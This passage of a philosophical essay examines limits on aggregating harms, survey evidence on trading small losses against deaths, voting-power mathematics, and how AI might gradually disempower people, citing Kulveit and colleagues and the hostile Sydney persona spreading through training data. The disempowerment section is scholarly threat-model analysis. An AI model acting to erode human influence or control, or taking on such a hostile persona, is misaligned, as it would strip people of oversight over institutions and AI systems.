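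Curran's conclusion is harder to accept when a society faces many such choices. Suppose New York faces a new one-in-ten-thousand danger every week for thirty years, and each time we save a hundred Texans instead. We would save 156,000 Texans, but the chance of losing New York would be about 14 percent, and the expected loss would be more than a million people. If we judged the thirty years as a single policy, each New Yorker's claim would have a strength of about 14, enough to count against a death. We would then have to protect New York, even though we should save the Texans every week if we judged each choice separately. Curran could reply that even a long series of efforts might do little to change the far future, but governments can often do more about floods and epidemics.

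Her argument doesn't depend on the victims being future or merely possible people. She assumes that future people have ordinary claims to our help, and the hundred million people in Arthur's case are already alive. Their claims are weak only because he can do so little for each of them. She acknowledges that the same reasoning might rule out much present-day work against natural disasters, which could instead be a reason to doubt limits on aggregation. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently forbid sacrificing one person for many people's convenience and still allow work against catastrophic risks.

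Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a similar practical conclusion from the ex ante view. It argues that a contractualist should prefer funding bednets through the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to reducing the risk of human extinction, because poor people alive today have much stronger individual claims.

That comparison seems right on the ex ante view, but it can also count against bednets. Suppose a net has a 0.3 percent chance of saving the child who sleeps under it. Her claim, with a strength of 0.3, would be 6,000 times as strong as a claim in Arthur's case but still too weak to count against the claim of a patient who is certain to die without treatment. We would have to treat one such patient rather than hand out a million nets and save about 3,000 children. Bednets do better on the ex post view, because the children's risks are largely independent and we can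 be almost sure of saving many children.

Rethink Priorities also argues that future people have very weak claims because any particular one is so unlikely to be born. This argument does depend on the victims being merely possible people. But not knowing who will be alive in 2200 doesn't make it unlikely that anyone will be.

### A person who may not be there

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a special role to uncertainty about whether a person exists. Suppose you must either pull the trigger of a revolver pointed at someone, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, you have a one-in-six chance of killing one person. Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist must destroy the box.

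The argument is that, under contractualism, we owe justifications to actual people. When we don't know whom we will affect, we can imagine the reasons of someone in a certain position, or *standpoint*, but those reasons matter only if somebody occupies it. If there is a person in the box, two people have equally strong complaints, and you could justify either choice. If the box is empty, pulling the trigger would endanger a real person for nobody's benefit. So destroying the box is justifiable either way, but pulling the trigger is justifiable only if someone is inside.

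This reasoning covers what would follow if the box were empty, but not if the chamber were empty. There are 36 equally likely combinations of chamber and box. In five, the gun would fire and the box is empty, so pulling the trigger would kill someone for nothing. In another five, the gun wouldn't fire and the box is occupied, so destroying the box would kill someone for nothing.

Zameska could reply that we owe the person facing the gun a justification whether or not the gun is loaded, and that on this version of contractualism we never discount her possible death. But the ex post view seemed to forbid flying because it does not discount unlikely deaths.

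More worryingly, if the box has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, the view still seems to imply that you should destroy it to spare one person a one-in-six risk. Zameska attributes this to contractualists' general refusal to aggregate, and suggests that they might discount a complaint by the chance that anyone is there to have it.

On that suggestion, which Zameska leaves for later work, the person facing the gun would have a full complaint however unlikely the gun was to fire. If the gun had a billion chambers and the box were as likely to be occupied as empty, a single person in the box would have only half a complaint, so we would still have to destroy the box. We would be accepting an even chance of killing someone to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone else.

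Zameska thinks the argument also gives a limited reason to prioritize identified victims over statistical ones, but many statistical victims certainly exist. We know every New Yorker by name, so the argument gives no reason to prioritize the Texans.

The argument matters more when our choice affects whether people will ever live. A catastrophe that ended humanity in 2300 would kill people who we can be fairly confident will exist. It would also prevent later generations from being born, so if we failed to stop it, nobody would ever occupy their standpoints. On Zameska's account, we would have much less reason to prevent the catastrophe for the sake of those later generations than for the sake of the people it would kill.

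## What people judge when asked to trade many small losses for one large one

Limited aggregationists rely heavily on what most people would say about particular cases. Tomlin quotes Larry Temkin's claim that "virtually all agree" it would be worse for fifty people to have a condition like quadriplegia than for virtually any number to have something like a slight cold. If most people don't agree, limited aggregation loses much of its appeal, because it also has trouble with mixed groups and risk. Health services have a practical reason to find out what people think, since they spend the public's money and need people to accept their decisions.

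### Oregon's list

The Oregon commission that put tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis in 1990 had ranked treatments by cost per *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health or anything equally valuable to the patient, such as ten years free of a problem that would have reduced her health by a tenth. Capping a tooth does little for each patient, but if caps are cheap enough, spending a fixed sum on them can produce more QALYs than spending it on surgery.

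Oregon once ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness. If the state had funded them in that order until the money ran out, it might have paid for tooth caps and let appendicitis patients die, as Voorhoeve (2018) explains in *Balancing small against large burdens*. Oregon abandoned the ranking after a public outcry.

The usual explanation is that the commission gave too little weight to people who were very ill. A Norwegian committee later proposed counting a QALY three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) consider an ailment that takes away a thousandth of a person's health each year from the age of twenty to eighty. They calculate that one death at twenty is as bad as a thousand cases of this ailment using ordinary QALYs, but as bad as three thousand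 under the Norwegian proposal.

Voorhoeve suspects that many people would object whatever the number. The Dutch healthcare institute's method fits that objection better because it sets a fixed floor. If an illness deprives a patient of less than a tenth of a QALY a year, the method gives its treatment no claim on public money that could save lives instead, however cheap the treatment is. Angry Oregonians could have favoured either remedy, so we need to ask people more precise questions.

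### Whether any number is enough

When everyone has the same amount at stake, most people think numbers matter. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, found that respondents rejected Taurek's claim that the number of victims is irrelevant. When someone could save either more or fewer people, respondents thought saving more was clearly permissible and often desirable, but rarely completely mandatory. This leaves some room for Taurek's view that saving fewer is permissible.

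Unequal harms are harder to study because small changes in the question can greatly change the answers. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser condition to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. One was a cyst on the hand that occasionally caused mild pain. Another was a meningioma, a benign growth in the tissue around the brain, which caused frequent and often debilitating headaches.

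Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, adapted these descriptions for an online experiment in the United States and analysed answers from 77 people. They asked how many patients with the lesser condition a hospital would have to treat before its manager *should* choose them over ten patients with appendicitis, rather than asking about equal benefits. People could enter a number or say that the manager should always choose the appendicitis patients.

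In a third study, Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked 827 participants, selected to represent the American population, to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of a less severe condition.

| Study | Ten people would otherwise have | The others would otherwise have | Respondents who always chose the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | Fatal appendicitis | A cyst | 40.5% |
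| Ubel and colleagues | Fatal appendicitis | A meningioma | 4.8% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | Fatal appendicitis | A cyst | 94% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | Fatal appendicitis | A damaged knee | 82% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | Fatal appendicitis | A meningioma | 68% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | Quadriplegia | Paralysis in one foot | 40% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | Quadriplegia | Paraplegia | 7% |

(For Ubel's students, "always chose the ten" means they answered that no number of cures would give an equal benefit.)

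In all three studies, people refused more often when the lesser harm was milder, as limited aggregationists would predict. But the first two studies found very different refusal rates, even though they used nearly the same illnesses. Small samples may explain part of the gap. The wording probably matters too, since Voorhoeve notes that Damschroder's team also got far more refusals when they asked what to choose than when they asked about benefits.

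So people may be more willing to agree that we *should* save the ten than that saving them does more good. This would count against Temkin's claim, which is about which outcome is worse, and fit better with Parfit's suggestion that many minor pains might be a worse outcome than one person's agony even though we should relieve the agony.

Kneer and Viehoff also asked about every other pairing of the four conditions. They found that 58 percent of respondents refused to trade in some of the six comparisons but not all, and classed these people as partial aggregationists. Another 39 percent refused in every comparison, and only 3 percent never refused. This is strong evidence against full aggregation as a common view, but weaker evidence for limited aggregation, because anyone who refused in five of the six comparisons counted as a partial aggregationist, as did anyone who refused only when the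 two harms were close.

Fifty-six percent said that no number of damaged knees could outweigh ten meningiomas, although respondents rated the two conditions as fairly similar in severity. Most also said that no number of meningiomas could outweigh ten deaths. Limited aggregationists need people to accept some trades between serious harms and to reject trades involving trivial ones, and this experiment provides much weaker evidence for the first than for the second.

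Damschroder's figures give it more support. Of the people who wouldn't accept a million lesser cases, 59 percent said that no number of people in the world would be enough. Voorhoeve assumes that this share was the same for both lesser harms, which gives 23.6 percent who would never trade quadriplegia for foot paralysis and 4.1 percent who would never trade it for paraplegia. The difference, 19.5 percent, is his estimate of the share who refused the first trade but accepted the second. He treats this as a minimum, because a paralysed foot is still a serious harm and more people might refuse to count a cyst.

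In another study, Frank Cowell and colleagues asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether it would be a good idea to take £1 from every rich person, however many there were, to give one poor person a large enough rise in income. A third both said yes and rejected the rule that the worst-off person always comes first. This pattern is similar, though losing £1 may make no difference to a rich person's life.

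*Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier survey by the same team, in which about half the respondents said that a poor person should not lose £1, however many rich people would each gain £100. The poor person had less money at stake than each rich person. Those respondents were protecting somebody who was already badly off, and some respondents in the health surveys may have refused for the same reason.

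(Rodriguez-Miguez and Pinto-Prades, in a 2002 study that Voorhoeve mentions, were among several teams to find that people often prefer to concentrate a fixed total of benefits on a few patients when the alternative is a very small benefit for each of many. People who give extra weight to severe illness would do the same, so this doesn't show that they would refuse to trade at any number.)

### People who won't rank the dying first

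Luptakova and Voorhoeve tried to avoid several of these problems. They asked a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom to advise the director of a health system with enough money for only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal autoimmune disorder, and the other would cure either paraplegia or a nail disease that caused minor discomfort.

Participants first said which programme should have priority if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would need to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that a number existed but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

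To the researchers' surprise, 44 percent of participants did not always give priority to the more severe condition even when the groups were the same size. Among the rest, more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation (more than 28 percent of the whole sample), and only a fifth gave answers that fit full aggregation (about 11 percent of the whole sample). Limited aggregation was clearly more popular than full aggregation, but these figures don't show that most people accept it.

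The 44 percent are puzzling, because both full and limited aggregationists would cure a hundred dying people before a hundred people with a nail disease. The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't rate the fatal disorder as the hardest to live with and the nail disease as the easiest. Perhaps some people think everyone who needs treatment should have equal access to it, however ill they are. Others may dislike being asked to choose.

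Damschroder's team found signs of the second explanation. When they reminded people that the group they didn't choose would go untreated, only 12 percent gave the two groups equal priority. When they asked which group would benefit more, 43 percent said the groups would benefit equally. People outraged by the idea of rationing and people less comfortable with numbers were more likely to give this answer.

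The same doubt applies to people who say that no number is enough. Some of the 39 percent who refused all six of Kneer and Viehoff's trades may firmly believe that we should always save the dying, but others may have objected to the exercise and given that answer as an easy way to avoid weighing a life against smaller losses.

### A headache as a tie-breaker

Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment, with 109 people, was based on Kamm's sore throat case. Cobras have bitten two women, and Sally has only enough antidote to save one. If Sally saves Ms Jones, she can also give Mr Jones an aspirin for a mild headache that would otherwise last half an hour. Of the people who read this version, 55 percent said Sally should toss a coin. In the other version, Mr Jones would have a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treated him now. Only 22 percent of the people who read that version chose the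 coin, and 67 percent said she should go to the Joneses.

Kneer and Viehoff count the first result against views on which a leftover headache breaks the tie once the two deaths cancel out. They include Hart's view among these, but his lower threshold for ties seems to fit both results rather well. A brief headache could fall below that threshold and a lifetime of weekly headaches above it. The second result is a problem for people who decide relevance once for the whole choice, unless they think enough weekly headaches could outweigh a death.

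### Whether people can grasp the numbers

Full aggregationists can accept all these findings and still reply, as they do in Jones's case, that people can't grasp such large numbers. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, quoted in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, said that one suffering man moved him deeply but that he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

Voorhoeve develops this into a more exact hypothesis, starting from a suggestion by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll that each extra person we save feels less important than the last. Explaining why people say "no number" also requires a ceiling on how important the total can feel, and that ceiling must be higher for worse harms. Suppose saving ten lives feels worth 20, while curing any number of cysts can never feel worth more than 5 and curing enough meningiomas can approach 50.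 Then no number of cured cysts will seem to outweigh the ten lives, but a large enough number of cured meningiomas will.

If people's sense of the total harm approaches a ceiling as the number of people harmed rises, their judgements are a poor guide, because the millionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's. But Voorhoeve finds little evidence for a ceiling. Young children asked to place 3 on a line from 0 to 10 put it near the middle, as if 3 were as far from 0 as from 10. By fourth grade they place it correctly. Even the untrained sense of number seems to be roughly logarithmic, so it grows ever more slowly without reaching a ceiling.

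This reply is less decisive than it looks. Suppose the felt importance of curing cysts goes up by one each time their number is multiplied by ten, and saving ten lives feels worth 12. Matching that would take a trillion cures, more than a hundred for every person alive. If a researcher then asked whether curing any number of people in the world would be enough, a respondent would truthfully say no, even though felt importance has no ceiling.

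In experiments with real money, people also ignore numbers that are easy to grasp. Schumacher and colleagues had 383 students in Munich choose how much of a good to provide. Each unit helped a poorer participant and took money from one, three, six or forty others. Students provided less when three people paid than when one did, but on average they provided the same amount whether three, six or forty people paid. This was true whether or not the students also gained.

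*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), by the same researchers, describes a later version of the game. For each unit provided, the person choosing and the poorer participant each gained 1, and each of 32 others lost 1. People provided 5.6 units on average, so the two gained 11.2 in total while the others lost 179.2. The researchers estimate that about 65 percent of participants were insensitive to group size in at least one of the ways they tested.

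A limited aggregationist couldn't defend that choice by calling the losses too small to count, because each payer lost as much per unit as the poorer participant gained. So people sometimes overlook numbers without a good moral reason, which could also explain some of the refusals in the surveys. It can't explain all of them, because Damschroder's respondents considered up to a million people in both of their choices, and far fewer refused when those people faced paraplegia than when they faced a paralysed foot. Kneer and Viehoff also found no significant link between refusing to trade and education or a liking for analytical thinking, although their sample was small.

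### The defenders' explanation

Voorhoeve proposes instead that people who refuse to trade are applying something like his own view, and compare individuals before they count how many people are affected. He traces this comparison to *sympathy* in Adam Smith's sense, which involves imagining being someone else. We can only do this for one person at a time.

Schumacher and colleagues also appeal to Smith, but to explain why people ignore costs they should have noticed. On their account, people imagine being a typical payer and forget how many payers there are. Both explanations could be correct, since imagining one person's position might be a fair way to compare a headache with a death but a bad way to divide money among 34 people. Explaining why people make a judgement therefore doesn't settle whether they should have counted the numbers.

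Voorhoeve proposes two ways to find out whether people who refuse to trade are following a principle. One is to compare their answers with their views on when a person may protect herself from a smaller loss instead of saving a stranger from a larger one. These should match if people use his relevance test. Someone who says that no number of lost fingers can outweigh a life, for example, should also say that she would have to give up her own finger to save a stranger.

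Kneer and Viehoff surveyed 138 people to see whether their judgments fit Voorhoeve's test. Two-thirds said that a hospital should save the life of one patient with a head injury rather than save any number of other patients' fingers. The researchers then asked for the worst injury a person would be morally required to accept to rescue someone from a burning building. Among those who had said that no number of fingers could outweigh a life, 41 percent said a rescuer needn't give up even one finger, compared with 60 percent of those who had said that enough fingers could. The difference is in the direction Voorhoeve's test predicts, but the overall correlation was weak and not statistically significant.

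As Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge, this doesn't refute him, because his claim is about what people are permitted to do, and respondents could be wrong about that. The burning building case also differs somewhat from his, because it requires people to injure themselves, whereas his man facing paraplegia only has to decide whose treatment to pay for. Still, two in five of the people who rejected the trade don't seem to have done so for the reason he gives.

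His second proposal is to look for choices that run in a circle, like those of the rescuer choosing between a life, arms and fingers. A limited aggregationist could choose this way, but a person who merely underrates large numbers wouldn't, because she would give each option the same importance whatever the alternative was. Inattentive people also contradict themselves in surveys, so researchers would need to find this particular circle more often than the reverse one. That result would be some of the best evidence that ordinary people believe in limited aggregation, even though critics use such circles as an objection to it.

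## What one person loses when influence over society shrinks

Anyone who limits aggregation needs to know how bad it is for one person to lose a little influence over society before deciding whether that loss counts. Such a loss is harder to picture than a cyst or a death.

### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because voters and consumers deliberately steer them, and partly because these institutions can't run without people's work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because we have never lived without it.

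In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. People get most of their money from work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. Strikes and boycotts will also be much less effective. A company that keeps people in charge may lose out to competitors that don't.

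Culture has also depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without healthy human communities to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out a similar persona in other companies' models.

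A government that depends on taxpayers, skilled workers, officials and willing soldiers has a reason to provide schools and political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, but a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about that. Elections might continue but would have less effect on what the government does.

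One institution can't easily make up for the failure of another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer depends on them.

The loss for each person could be mild or terrible. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outcompete them for resources. A person who can't get food clearly has a strong claim. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they have less and less control over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them.

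The strength of a person's claim is much harder to judge in the relative version. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats it as possible for people to remain prosperous while permanently losing any real say over the direction of civilisation. It uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1 but leaves open how influence is divided among people. Humanity as a whole might score well because a few thousand people direct the AI systems, even if everyone else has almost no influence.

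People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and their assistants change the values that the work expresses, the economy could drift away from what people value while people still do much of the work.

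### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold this way. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds up the loss of influence and leave out feedback that would slow it. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its effects, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may form coalitions and demand new policies before that happens. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

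The likelihood of resistance is a good objection to any story in which billions of people give up their influence without a serious fight, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it. They think companies would use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and policy, and that a government with advanced AI could predict and stop protests. People might also get little warning. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do every job.

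Much therefore depends on whether people organise while institutions still need them. If Jedlička is right that they probably will, the loss is less likely, but it would be just as bad for anyone who suffered it. The loss may also seem small, because most people have very little influence over their society today.

### The chance of deciding an outcome

We can calculate how little influence one person has in an election. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a person's voting power as the probability that her vote decides the result. A person can have a vote and still have no power. Suppose four voters have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three have a majority between them, so the person with 2 votes can never change the result.

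A standard model, which goes back to the British scientist Lionel Penrose in 1946, treats every vote as an independent toss of a fair coin. A single vote matters only when the others split evenly. With *n* voters, the chance of this is about √(2/(π*n*)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. The chance is this high because the tosses almost cancel out, so the typical margin among a million voters is only about a thousand votes.

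Now suppose 3,000 of the million agree to always vote the same way. Their bloc is three times as large as the typical margin among everyone else. A person outside the bloc can decide the election only if the other outsiders vote against the bloc's choice by a margin of almost exactly 3,000. The probability of this is about *e*<sup>−4.5</sup>, or 1.1 percent, of the probability of an even split.

| | Everyone votes separately | 3,000 people vote as a bloc |
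|---|---|---|
| Chance that one outsider's vote decides the election | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 114,000 |
| Chance that an outsider gets the result she votes for | 50.04% | 50.0004% |
| Chance that the bloc's choice decides the election | No bloc | 99.7% |

The outsider has lost about 99 percent of her voting power, but she gets the result she wants in only about one fewer election out of every 2,500. If influence matters to her only as a way of getting the results she prefers, she has lost almost nothing.

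The bloc's members do better, each having about a 1 in 69 chance of deciding the whole election if they settle their common vote by majority. Gelman calculates that, in a simple model, a coalition is best for its own members when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or 1,400 people here. But under the coin model, average voting power is highest when nobody forms blocs, and the bloc of 3,000 would reduce that average by about 93 percent.

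Real elections are very different from coin tosses because people influence each other and one side usually has more support. Gelman and colleagues note that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century ended in a tie, though about 500 had margins under 1,000 votes. If those margins were spread evenly, we would expect a tie about once in 80,000 elections. If 150,000 people had voted in each election by tossing coins, about forty of the 20,000 elections would have ended in a tie.

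The 99 percent loss also depends on modeling voters as coin tosses. Suppose instead that the margin among a million voters typically varies by 50,000 votes, or five percentage points. Without a bloc, an outsider then has only about a 1 in 63,000 chance of deciding the election. A bloc of 3,000 would reduce that chance by about 0.2 percent, and a 99 percent reduction would require a bloc of roughly 150,000. A small group that votes together can therefore take nearly all of everyone else's power only when the other voters are very evenly divided.

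Voting power also leaves out much of what we mean by influence. It measures what happens if one person changes her vote and nobody else does, so it excludes her ability to persuade others. It also doesn't measure how candidates treat her, though Gelman and colleagues point out that campaigns may work harder for votes that are more likely to be decisive. A person who never expects to cast the deciding vote can still benefit when politicians compete for people like her.

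### Standing below other people

Someone outside the bloc could object to it for a reason that has little to do with results. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it helps people live together as equals, not because it gives them what they want or amounts to a kind of self-government.

A review of Kolodny's book, *The Pecking Order* (2024), describes the underlying idea as a claim against inferiority, which a person has when she is subordinate to others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Kolodny (2024) considers this a freestanding value, so he thinks other harms can't fully explain what is wrong with social hierarchy. He relies on many examples in which the other explanations seem inadequate, and asks doubtful readers to judge the argument as a whole.

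On this view, we should compare a person's influence with other people's. If an electorate grows from one million to two million, each voter's chance of deciding the result in the coin model falls by about 29 percent, but nobody becomes anyone else's inferior. If one person controls the bloc of 3,000 votes, she chooses almost every government. Each other voter's chance of deciding the result falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but they now live under someone they have almost no power to defeat.

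This also suggests that comfort doesn't make up for powerlessness. A generous ruler's favourite may get more of what he wants than an ordinary citizen does and still be the ruler's inferior. Kolodny (2022) argues in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* that people's rights against invasion and their interest in better lives don't together explain some familiar moral claims. If he is right, people paid an income from AI profits might still have a complaint about who decides how much they get.

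The claim Kolodny describes, however, is only against being inferior to "another natural individual", that is, another person. It applies easily if adopters use AI to gain power over everyone else, but it doesn't clearly apply if AI systems that nobody controls leave us all equally powerless, even though each of us might then have even less influence.

Kolodny's *Replies* to critics suggests that we could either give people equal influence over the material and symbolic frameworks that shape a society, or change those frameworks so that they don't give some people more power, authority or unearned regard than others. So people might have a complaint about an automated economy that puts some of them above others, even if nobody designed it to do so.

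*Democracy and Social Equality* argues, against Kolodny, that unequal power doesn't in itself make people socially unequal, but does so only when it happens to affect their social relations. This seems right for small differences in power. I can live beside a town councillor as an equal even though she has more say over the bus timetable. The claim is less convincing when one group decides almost everything and nobody else can remove it, because it is hard to see how the others could still be its equals.

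Inferiority is also difficult to compare with a headache or a death, but Voorhoeve's relevance test gives a rough guide. If I could save a stranger's life only by permanently giving up my vote, most people would probably say that I should. But I surely wouldn't have to accept a lifetime under someone else's orders. So losing one vote in a society that stays free may be too small a loss to count against a life, whereas becoming subordinate in most parts of one's life may be large enough. How much other people control a person's life matters more here than her chance of deciding an election.

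### Control that people have only together

In the coin model, each of the million voters has at most a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result, but together they always decide it. If a government abolished elections, each voter would lose that small chance, and together they would lose all their control. We can't measure this collective loss by adding up the individual chances, because they come to about 800 and there is only one result to decide.

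Kulveit and colleagues think permanently losing this kind of control would be a catastrophe even if nobody's life got worse than it is now, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends that people choose. Someone who judges outcomes as a whole can count this as a great loss, but a contractualist like Scanlon can reject a principle on this ground only if it is a loss to someone in particular.

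But shared control also protects each person. People who can replace their government can stop it from neglecting them. If this protection reduces everyone's lifetime risk of destitution from 6 percent to 1 percent, losing it raises each person's risk by 5 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. My share of the control may be negligible, but I still get the full protection.

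People lose security when this protection goes, even if nothing bad ever happens. Scanlon follows the English philosopher John Stuart Mill in treating security as something we all have particularly strong reason to want. In Scanlon's example of privacy, we want other people not to intrude on us, and we also want to be justifiably confident that they won't. A person who lives well only as long as the owners of AI systems remain generous doesn't have this confidence. She therefore has a personal reason to object, which a contractualist can weigh against other people's reasons.

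Loss of security seems to me the most useful measure of what a comfortable person would lose, because it applies even if she never had much influence. To use it, we need to know how likely the people in control are to neglect or mistreat her. We should also avoid counting the same loss more than once. A woman who has lost her protection against destitution may feel insecure and subordinate, but those feelings may be so bad partly because she is at risk of destitution.

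### Small losses to the same person

People may lose their influence in steps too small to seem worth objecting to. Parfit (1984) describes a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

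Each victim suffers the effects of all thousand button presses, so we would be wrong to dismiss the presses as trivial just because each one has little effect on any one victim. Because this reasoning adds up effects only within one life, even someone who rejects all aggregation across people can agree that each victim has a very strong claim. The football viewers' losses, by contrast, fall on different people.

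Many small losses of influence could add up to a large loss for one person. Suppose a thousand organisations replace their staff with AI, and each decision takes away a thousandth of whatever influence an ordinary person has left. She ends up with about 37 percent of what she had. If each decision takes away half a percent instead, she ends up with less than 1 percent. In either case, it would be misleading to tell her only that she had suffered a thousand small losses.

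The losses may also make each other worse. A worker can use her vote to protect her income, and use her income to pay for a campaign to protect her vote, so losing both is probably worse than the two losses would suggest separately. But we also have to count what she gains from AI, such as cheaper goods or better medicine. Someone who loses a little influence and gains ten healthy years may be better off overall, though on Kolodny's view she could still have a complaint about her standing.

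Scanlon gives a different example from Parfit, in which people pollute air, food or water. Each act may cost other people less than ten cents or shorten their lives by less than a minute. But if a million people act this way, each victim could lose up to $100,000 and almost two years of life.

This is one reason why Scanlon's contractualism judges principles rather than single acts. A person can object to a principle because of everything that would happen to her if people generally followed it. For influence, we should therefore ask what an ordinary person would lose if every organisation were free to replace people with AI whenever it was profitable, rather than what she loses when one organisation does so.

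In 2025, Scanlon admitted that he had overlooked how much most of these cases depend on shared norms. Breaking an established rule about pollution usually has trivial consequences, so they can't be what makes it wrong. The total harm explains why we need the rule, and that need explains why breaking it is wrong. Under his *Principle of Established Practices*, if we need some practice to prevent a result that each of us has strong reason not to want, and people widely accept one that isn't unfair or needlessly burdensome, it is wrong not to comply.

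This also explains when it makes sense to ask, "What if everybody did that?" If everyone drove through Harvard Square at five o'clock every Wednesday morning, nobody could move. But one person does nothing wrong by driving through then, because we don't need a rule to stop everyone else. The question is a good objection only when others are already holding back because of a rule that protects us all.

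Scanlon thinks that when we need a norm and don't have one, people should say that they think one is needed and that they are willing to comply with it, perhaps by publicly setting an example. Quietly doing the right thing is not enough, because there may be many possible rules, and secretly following one does little to get it accepted. He thinks this applies even when there seems to be only one obvious solution, such as no longer polluting a river.

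Norms can't be the whole explanation, because a torturer shouldn't need an established rule to know that he mustn't press the button. But he presumably has no good reason to press it, whereas people pollute for good reasons, such as heating their homes and growing food. In those cases we need a norm to settle how much each person may pollute. Using AI is more like polluting, since there can be good reasons for it. A hospital that automates its paperwork, for example, may have more time for patients.

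Scanlon also notes that small burdens can add up for the people who have to comply. Someone who lives beside a pond where children often play unsupervised may have to keep jumping in to save them, which gives her and her neighbours a reason to put up a fence or hire a lifeguard. Similarly, a company could probably afford to keep people in charge of one decision, but if it did so every time while its competitors automated, it might go out of business. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, companies that choose on their own not to automate would not protect anyone's influence for long.

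A shared rule could make restraint practical and limit each person's total loss. But the duty to help establish one is vague. Scanlon doesn't say how much anyone has to give up for it. An adopter could support a rule that keeps people in charge of certain decisions, a tax that pays everyone an income, or something else. These rules would protect different things. The income would help people who might otherwise become poor, but it wouldn't restore any of their say in how society is run.

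## Concentrated gains from AI against influence lost by billions

Nobody can yet say how much influence each person will lose because of AI, or how much adopters will gain. No published work seems to use limits on aggregation to decide how people should share AI's gains and losses. The following example and its numbers are therefore invented.

Suppose ten million adopters each gain 5 units of well-being from AI, while each of eight billion other people loses some influence. On the earlier scale, a death was 100 units, paralysis 50 and a headache 0.001. A claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. The loss could take four forms:

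- *Slight loss*: each of the eight billion is certain to lose 0.01, which is ten times as bad as a headache.
- *Accumulated loss*: each of them suffers a thousand slight losses, or 10 units in all, and each adopter still gains only 5 from the whole process.
- *Separate risks*: each of them has an independent 5 percent chance of losing 60.
- *Shared risk*: there is a 0.5 percent chance that all eight billion lose 60, and otherwise nobody loses anything.

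| View | Slight loss | Accumulated loss | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Losers, 80 million to 50 million | Losers, 80 billion to 50 million | Losers, 24 billion to 50 million | Losers, 2.4 billion to 50 million |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Adopters, 50 million to 0 | Losers, 80 billion to 50 million | Losers, 24 billion to 50 million | Adopters, 50 million to 0 |
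| Limited aggregation, ex post | Adopters, 50 million to 0 | Losers, 80 billion to 50 million | Losers, 24 billion to 0 | Adopters, 50 million to 0 |
| Francis's view | Adopters, 50 million to 0 | Losers, 80 billion to 50 million | Losers, 24 billion to 50 million | Losers, 2.4 billion to 50 million |
| Pairwise comparison, ex ante | Adopters, 5 to 0.01 | Losers, 10 to 5 | Adopters, 5 to 3 | Adopters, 5 to 0.3 |
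| Pairwise comparison, ex post | Adopters, 5 to 0.01 | Losers, 10 to 5 | Losers, 60 to 5 | Adopters, 5 to 0.3 |

### Losses that are certain

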